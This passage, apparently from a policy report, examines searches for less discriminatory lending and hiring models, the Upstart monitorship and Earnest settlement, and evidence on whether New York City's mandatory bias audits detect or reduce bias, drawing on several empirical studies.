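It is too easy to prove that an alternative exists using past data. A rule could select every qualified person in the employer's old records and everybody who has applied since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap in selection rates between groups of recent applicants, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues point out that no clear line separates this rule from a complex model that has memorised its data. By the time a case reaches court, the claimant may have seen all the data, leaving none for a fair test. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by its projected performance on new people, and accept that judges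 will need a standard of reasonableness to decide which projections to believe. A regulator could do a little better by testing the alternative on the next few months of applications. That would reveal its selection rates, though in lending it would take years to learn who repays.

A firm may choose between two models that look identical and learn after launch that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues would use only the data from before launch to judge whether the firm did something wrong, though all the data together are more informative for deciding which model it should use from now on. They leave it to courts to decide how to reconcile these two uses of the data, but a regulator could order the firm to switch models without penalizing it.

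Deciding whether any model beats the current one is also NP-hard, even with complete information about the population. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, with the same information, a firm can efficiently find a model as close to the best possible one as it likes. If the law ignored trivial improvements, this difficulty would mostly cease to be a defence.

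They also tried a simple search. For each type of model, they retrained 10,000 versions by resampling the training data or changing a random starting value. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured that model's gap on another set. On American income data, this reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and method. One type of model became slightly more useful, while another became somewhat less useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not detectably reduce it.

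When tested on new people, the chosen model was often not the fairest of the 100. It was the fairest between 30% and 73% of the time in the income data, and less than 2% of the time in the credit data. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later looks fairer. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model might serve as evidence against the company. That seems reasonable only if the company's own tests showed at the time that the rejected model was fairer, because otherwise the rule would punish companies for searching widely.

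### Upstart and the accuracy it would not give up

The most detailed public record of a search concerns Upstart, a platform whose models approve and price consumer loans partly using borrowers' education. In December 2020, after a consumer group criticised this, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm worked with two analytics companies, including BLDS, which is now suing over the federal lending rule.

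The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes the search, which was triggered when a group's impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. The monitor then tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and settings. It would reject any candidate model that created a new significant disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for some groups.

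The monitor found a model with a smaller gap for Black applicants that it considered likely viable. Upstart had by then updated its own model, so the monitor recommended using the search method on future versions instead of adopting that alternative. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a model could lose under the method.

Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better. It splits its data into parts, tests the model on each part in turn and averages the results. The monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points, so another sample of similar borrowers could easily have given a result 10 points higher or lower. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, so the monitor concluded that it should also accept an alternative whose average error was up to 10 points worse.

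Upstart compared the two models directly on the same borrowers. Suppose the current model's errors on five parts of the data are 500, 520, 480, 510 and 490, and the alternative's are about 6 points higher on each. The monitor would accept the alternative because that difference is smaller than the standard error of the current model's average, which is about 7. Upstart would reject it because it did worse on every part.

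Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a model is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy matters, which was the monitor's concern. The monitor's interval is a poor measure of that too, because it shrinks as the data grow. With 15 parts instead of five, the monitor's calculation gives about 5 points instead of 10, although a loss of 7 points would cost Upstart's investors the same in both cases.

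In one test that supported its position, the monitor trained two models on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the original's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, so most of the original's advantage disappeared within months. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the monitor had used later data to decide which variables to drop from the alternative and could not run the test on Upstart's full model.

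The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse over the proposed standard. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but maintained that this standard would unacceptably compromise its model's accuracy. Upstart's business depends on lenders and investors who care a great deal about small errors in predicted returns.

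Relman Colfax replied that a company that insists on equal measured accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative. This is compatible with the claim that equally accurate alternatives almost always exist. Developers choose the current model because it scored best on their accuracy measure, so nearly every alternative will score a little worse on it, and part of the current model's lead will be due to luck.

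### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts took a different route with the student loan company Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law.

The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Until 2017, one model also scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state treated this as a violation of federal credit law and also as an unfair practice under state law. The CFPB has since deleted the effects test from its rules under the federal law. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the case as one of several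 in which states acted as federal enforcement declined.

The settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, requires Earnest to test its lending models every year and to retrain or modify them where necessary to comply with discrimination law. The clauses on testing and retraining don't specify a tolerance or an acceptable loss of accuracy. Earnest must also keep an inventory of every lending model it has "used or developed", with its data, settings and test results. If that includes models Earnest built but never launched, the state could see which alternatives were available, and a dispute like the one with Upstart could easily arise there.

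### Cost, race and when to stop

The Upstart search took most of two years, but much of that time probably went on safeguards that let outsiders work with confidential data. A company searching its own models wouldn't need those safeguards. Black and colleagues think that adding a disparity measure to the usual tuning costs little. They think firms should be expected to take any step that recovers its cost, to follow practices that others have shown to work, and to spend more when the gap is larger. But Upstart planned to use its newest search method only when the impact ratio fell below 0.80, because of operating costs. A small employer that buys its software can't retrain it, so a search duty would have to fall mainly on vendors.

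The harder objection concerns race, because the Office of Legal Counsel would treat choosing a model for its smaller racial gap as intentional discrimination. Black and colleagues answer that the finished model applies the same rule to everyone, so no decision about an individual depends on race. The employer in the example also had no business reason to prefer its current tool to the second model, so the 15 qualified people from group A who lose out under the second model had no claim to be judged by the current tool. If courts side with the Office of Legal Counsel, a regulator in the United States could not safely require employers to search for models with smaller racial gaps.

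The reply also covers some kinds of search better than others, and more efficient searches may have a weaker legal defence. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. Upstart's newer method is closer to that, because a second model monitors disparities during training and pushes the first to reduce them.

Making a model more accurate can also hurt a disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, which suggests that the lender underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race to the model would correct the error but would probably raise prices for Black borrowers. It would also break fair lending law, so the law already makes lenders give up some accuracy.

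The last complaint is that a company can always build one more model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) draws on the economics of search, which studies when to stop looking. If candidates come from the same random procedure, the chance that the next one beats all n before it is 1/(n + 1), or 1% after 99 candidates. A regulator could let a company stop once 300 new candidates in a row had failed to beat its best model by a stated margin. If more than 1% of candidates could beat it by that margin, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule does not cover models built from different data, so the regulator would also have to list the kinds of change a company must try.

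### How much accuracy should a company give up?

A regulator that requires a search would still have to set numbers. It would need a threshold that triggers the search, such as Upstart's 0.90, unless every company must search regardless of its gap. It would also have to decide how much loss of accuracy to accept, which becomes the most contested number. Upstart accepted essentially none, the lenders interviewed in 2026 accepted 1–2%, and Relman Colfax knew of institutions that would accept almost 5% on a common measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad. These percentages refer to different measures, so a regulator could not simply pick one.

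A regulator could hold companies to their own standards. If a lender keeps using a model until its performance has dropped by 5%, it can hardly reject an alternative that narrows the gap between groups because performance would drop by 2%. Upstart usually updated its model only for an improvement of at least one point, which suggests that a one-point loss also mattered little to the company. However, companies could get around this approach by tightening their written internal limits without changing their practice.

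Setting the accepted loss at zero works badly where the records are unreliable, though it would please people who think the law should never make a business worse at its job. In the earlier example of label bias, a model that selected 80 of the 100 underrated people in group B, instead of 20, would halve the gap to 6 points. A strict rule would reject this model because its accuracy measured against the managers' ratings would fall from 80% to 77%, even though its accuracy measured against the truth would rise from 77% to 80%.

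Where the records are reliable, stating the loss in money would be clearer. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default. An alternative model that raised the default rate by 0.1 percentage points would cost it $600,000 a year. If the model also approved 1,000 more applicants from the disadvantaged group, each extra approval would cost $600. American regulators have accepted such costs before. In cases against the finance companies of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB proposed alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue. Whether $600 is too much is a political question, but people can debate it without knowing what an error score is.

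## Do mandatory bias audits find and reduce bias?

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of hiring software, so most of the evidence on mandatory audits comes from there. Few employers have published an audit, and the published audits report very few low impact ratios. Researchers need an independent check of the same system to find out whether an audit detects bias. To measure whether audits reduce bias, they need to compare gaps before and after audits, or at audited and unaudited employers, but the way New York wrote its law makes that almost impossible.

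### How many employers publish an audit?

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students investigated 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), searching for audits as a job applicant might and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 of the required notices to applicants (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

The employers in the sample were mainly ones that hire Cornell graduates. Some were included because the team already knew they had published an audit, which probably raised the rate. But the students also missed some reports. When the team later contacted employers, 26 replied and two supplied an audit.

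An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such software or have decided that the law doesn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which of these explains it. The 5% is therefore not a compliance rate, although later papers sometimes quote it as one. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

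The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and interviews and references 30% each therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score and the interview 50% each does not. An employer that has never written down its weights could describe its process either way, which makes it easy to say that the law doesn't apply.

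Public audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Bommasani and colleagues, the Stanford-led team that studied pymetrics, cite an estimate that over 90% of American employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, though many of them don't hire in New York or fall outside the law's definition.

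### What the published audits leave out

The reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Hiring software may be that even-handed, or employers may publish mostly the good results. Suppose 100 employers commission an audit and 40 of them get a low ratio. If half of the employers with good results publish them and only one in 20 of the others does, the public sees 30 good audits and two bad ones. About 6% of the published audits are bad, compared with 40% of all the audits.

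Some evidence suggests that some employers withhold unfavorable audits. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These are recollections by people who sell audits, and nobody can check them against the unpublished reports. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

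Hiding a bad audit can be a rational choice. By one calculation, breaking the law costs at most $547,500 a year, based on the top fine of $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit that cites the published ratio could cost far more.

Even an honestly published audit can miss gaps between groups. Employers used the 2% exemption for small groups to leave out 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. The city's use of the median score in place of the employer's cut-off also causes errors. In a test on real recruitment data described in *Bias audit laws* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2024), the auditors found a low pass rate for Black candidates at the median, and also found a low pass rate for candidates of two or more races when they used the company's actual cut-off.

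### Enforcement by the city

The DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, relies mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know what software an employer used. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of the 17 might not be violations, but a few borderline cases would not explain so large a difference. The department had also not consulted the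 city's technology office, which had agreed to help it judge which tools the law covers.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the department has more money and staff and is generally enforcing the laws it oversees more aggressively, but this is not specific to the hiring law. As recently as August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" under that law for low risk.

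### Which weakness matters most?

Weak enforcement is one explanation for the poor results. Critics also blame the lack of a minimum ratio and the fact that employers decide whether the law covers them and choose and pay their own auditors. The available data can't separate these causes, but employers' discretion over whether they are covered is probably the most important. A minimum ratio or a more independent auditor makes no difference if an employer has decided it needs no audit, and an inspector can hardly prove that decision wrong without learning how much weight the employer's recruiters give a score.

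Wright and colleagues would therefore require audits of any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. A drawback of this broader definition is that some employers would have to audit scores that their recruiters barely look at. Wright and colleagues also suggest that employers file their audits in one public repository.

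Without a minimum ratio, no result counts as a failure, so auditors have less reason to falsify one. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 takes on legal risk and gains nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest a legal minimum, even a blunt and arbitrary one. They also note that employers have no safe harbour, which would protect them from liability for results they disclose. A minimum without that protection could make matters worse, because an employer that published a low ratio would be admitting to a violation.

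The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random selection of plants, Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

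New York bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Still, the Gujarat result may not carry over fully, because an inspector can check a pollution audit by measuring the chimney again but needs the applicants' records to repeat a bias audit.

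### Passing overall and failing by job

An audit that pools many jobs can miss gaps even if everyone involved is honest. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, gives the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs (quoted by Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). With invented numbers, it might look like this:

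| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 500 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Finance jobs | 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 950 of 2,000 | 0.95 |

The extra warehouse workers from group B almost offset the group's shortfall in finance jobs, but a person rejected for a finance job gains nothing from someone else's warehouse job.

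Bommasani and colleagues found such hidden gaps on a large scale at pymetrics, where every racial group's pooled ratio passed. For each group, they tested every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated that they belonged to it. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

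| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Showing adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 26% | 15% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Grouping only similar jobs still hides most of these disparities. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.81, but 17% of individual positions failed. The city's example audit appears to merge data from several employers, so an auditor who followed it would probably have reported the reassuring overall figures for pymetrics.

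Researchers funded by pymetrics had earlier inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues worked under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto their findings. The conclusions may differ for reasons other than funding, since the earlier team examined how the company built its models and the later one examined what happened to applicants. The comparison suggests that a sound development procedure doesn't guarantee a small gap between groups when the models are used.

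The study has limits. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and other vendors' tools may behave differently. The researchers also could not tell who would have done the job well, so some of the gaps might be justified.

### From application to shortlist

A bias audit under New York's law examines the software, but people usually make the later decisions. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the whole process at Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an agency analyst chooses search terms and enters them in TalentClue, a commercial platform. The platform returns matching profiles, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

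Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. The shortlists for particular kinds of job looked less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
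| Paying over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |

Following candidates through the stages also helps show where a gap arises. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Much of the gap therefore arose when the analyst chose from the search results, although TalentClue's ranking of the profiles may have influenced the choice. An auditor who tested only which profiles the platform returned would have missed that part of the gap.

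The audit could not establish why the gaps arose. The agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms or their reasons for rejecting candidates. TalentClue let the analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not disclose how its matching works, even to the agency. The data contained no qualifications or work experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. The data also included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

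The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, conducts audits, so readers may want to treat that recommendation with some caution, but this doesn't affect the measured gaps.

### A model that predicts the wrong thing

A careful audit can also check a model against the wrong target. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that choosing patients by need would have raised the share of Black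 patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That estimate comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict. When the researchers trained their own models, changing the prediction target from total cost to the number of chronic conditions produced a smaller improvement, raising the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14% to 27%.

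Conventional audits could easily have missed the problem. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the software was well calibrated for the costs it was designed to predict. An impact ratio would have wrongly suggested that the software favoured Black patients, because they were about 12% of the patients in the study and 17.7% of those selected. The researchers found the bias only because they compared the scores with medical records.

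An auditor who tests a hiring tool against managers' ratings faces the label bias problem described earlier. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal. An institution could record all of this and still be wrong about the proxy. To check it, an auditor needs a second measure of the outcome, such as medical records, and not just the model's inputs and outputs.

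### When the gap changes after testing

Amsterdam's experience shows why a test before launch may not be enough. The city developed a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for closer investigation. It did not use nationality or sex, but in early tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. After the developers gave some records more weight in the training data, the gap shrank.

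In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

With so few applications, chance may explain part of the reversal, and the 2023 applicants may also have differed from those in the older records. Either way, the model would have passed an audit that ended before the pilot. The later check worked because the city kept measuring and was willing to drop a project it had spent years on. A vendor whose revenue depends on the product might have been slower to drop it.

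Gaps can also narrow without any deliberate correction. At Barcelona Activa, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, and Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate intervention. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the percentage-point gap even if the ratio between the two rates stayed the same. But the women's rate also rose from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9 of the men's rate, so the overall decline can't be the whole explanation. If the city had introduced an audit law in 2018, the law's supporters could have mistakenly credited it with the entire improvement.

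### Have audits led to less bias?

The clearest evidence that an audit can change a product comes from face analysis software. Researchers reported in 2018 that products from three companies misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini later retested the products. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and the new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Products from two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

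The comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured the two unnamed companies the first time, and the named companies knew what kind of test to expect. But the size and speed of the change make it likely that the publicity contributed.

The health study also led to a correction. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined cost with health. In tests, the new target reduced the measured bias by 84%, but the tests did not measure how many patients later received better care.

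In both cases, outsiders chose what to measure, published the result and identified a problem the developer could fix. No law required either audit. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, who mostly lease their software and can't retrain it. It sets no target and lets employers decide whether the public sees anything. A court settlement over Meta's housing advertisements did set binding targets, and outside researchers could see the audience change.

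Hilliard and colleagues, like other defenders of the New York law, call it a first step, but they accept that an audit of outcomes alone can't prevent bias elsewhere in a tool. All four work for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits. Wright and colleagues, who don't sell audits, also think the law makes employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them.

Some employers have evidently given up automated hiring tools in response to New York City's law. One told Wright and colleagues that it uses such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Nobody knows whether this helps applicants. A recruiter who replaces the software may be more or less biased than the software,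 and the law requires no figures on human decisions.

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that borrows from New York's, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, but it requires employers only to notify applicants about the software, not to audit it for bias. Courts may still consider an employer's voluntary testing when they judge a discrimination claim.
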